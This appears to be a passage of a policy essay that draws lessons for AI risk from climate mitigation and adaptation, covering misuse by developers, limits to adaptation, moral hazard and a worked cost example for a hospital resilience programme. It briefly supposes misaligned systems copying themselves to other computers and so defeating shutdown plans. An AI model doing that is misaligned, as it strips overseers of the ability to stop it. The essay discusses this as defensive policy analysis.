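Backups and software patches protect people from criminals, but they do little against a company or government that controls the most powerful system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by a system's own designers the most straightforward case of misuse, so they want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and thieves as well as ordinary users. They also recommend steps that should reduce both misuse and misalignment, including risk assessments by outsiders, clearer liability and less racing between developers. Among technical approaches, they favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it.

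### Limits to adaptation

Climate policy is a clear example of protection that depends on prevention. The IPCC's sixth assessment, the latest, found in 2022 that some ecosystems, including some warm-water coral reefs, had already reached hard limits to adaptation. Some small farmers and coastal households had reached soft limits, which more money or better government could overcome. Above 1.5°C of warming, freshwater shortages could become a hard limit for small islands and for regions that depend on melting snow and glaciers.

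Cutting emissions keeps the climate within the range where adaptation works. For example, better pipes and storage tanks are a good investment for an island only while it has enough fresh water to fill them.

Prevention can help keep AI resilience measures effective. For example, a plan to shut down a misaligned system remains workable if developers don't release systems that can copy themselves to other computers. Climate researchers can link many limits of adaptation to a temperature, but nobody has made a similar list for AI of the abilities that would defeat each defence. With such a list, developers would know which abilities to hold back until defences improve.

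### Measures that affect both aims

Some climate measures serve both mitigation and adaptation. Insulation reduces the energy people use for heating and keeps homes cooler in a heatwave. Mangrove forests store carbon and shelter coasts from storms.

Adapting to climate change can hinder mitigation. Air conditioning saves lives in extreme heat, but if coal plants supply the electricity, it adds to the warming that increases the need for it. Many of the refrigerants that leak from cooling units are also powerful greenhouse gases. Cleaner electricity removes much of the conflict. Mitigation can also hinder adaptation, for example when crops grown for fuel take water that farmers need in a drought.

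AI systems that guard a power grid may catch a misaligned system faster than people could, but engineers may come to depend on them, which makes AI harder to switch off. Better alignment would make that dependence safer. Training engineers to run the grid by hand protects customers and also makes it easier for a regulator to withdraw a dangerous system.

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, releasing a powerful model for anyone to download helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. But they say it also gives more people the chance to misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that users run it with its alignment intact. AISI adds that a developer can't undo such a release, so waiting is safer when it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

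### An alternative to moral hazard

Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) argue in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* that the idea of moral hazard has misled climate policy. An insurer has one main tool, the insurance policy, so it estimates how careless its customers will become and sets the terms to match. A government has many tools. If a sea wall makes people less willing to cut emissions, the government can build the wall and also give people a financial reason to cut them. Policymakers miss that option if they ask only whether the wall is still worth building once people relax.

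Jebari and colleagues also worry that the phrase itself does harm. If experts keep warning that protection might replace emission cuts, politicians and the public may start to see it as a possible replacement.

One proposal is to study "risk-response feedback", meaning all the ways a set of policies changes both the climate and people's behaviour. A sea wall might both reassure people and alarm them, so its overall effect depends on the size of each response and on what else the government does.

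This approach would change how a government judges a hospital resilience programme. Suppose the programme directly prevents $6 million of losses from AI failures. It also takes money from alignment research, which adds $3 million of losses, and developers respond to the extra safety by cutting their tests, which adds another $2 million. Incident reports from the hospitals help developers prevent $1 million of losses. The programme's net benefit is therefore $2 million. If a rule costing $500,000 kept developers from cutting their tests, the net benefit would rise to $3.5 million. A study of moral hazard alone would find the developers' response but could miss the value of the incident reports and the case for the rule.

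The proposal is modest, and Jebari and colleagues say they are happy to agree with readers who find it obvious. They don't estimate the size of any response or test their claim that talk of moral hazard encourages substitution. They are right that governments can pursue several policies at once, but a government with a fixed budget must still choose how much to spend on each. The term "moral hazard" also remains useful for asking who bears a loss, which matters when a government chooses between a liability law and a testing rule.

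Their most practical suggestion, taken from earlier work by McLaren and colleagues, is to set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon dioxide from the air, so that progress on one can't excuse failure on the other. A government could do the same for AI. It could require developers to test powerful models for a minimum number of weeks and hospitals to be able to work without AI for a minimum number of days, and relax neither requirement because the other was met.
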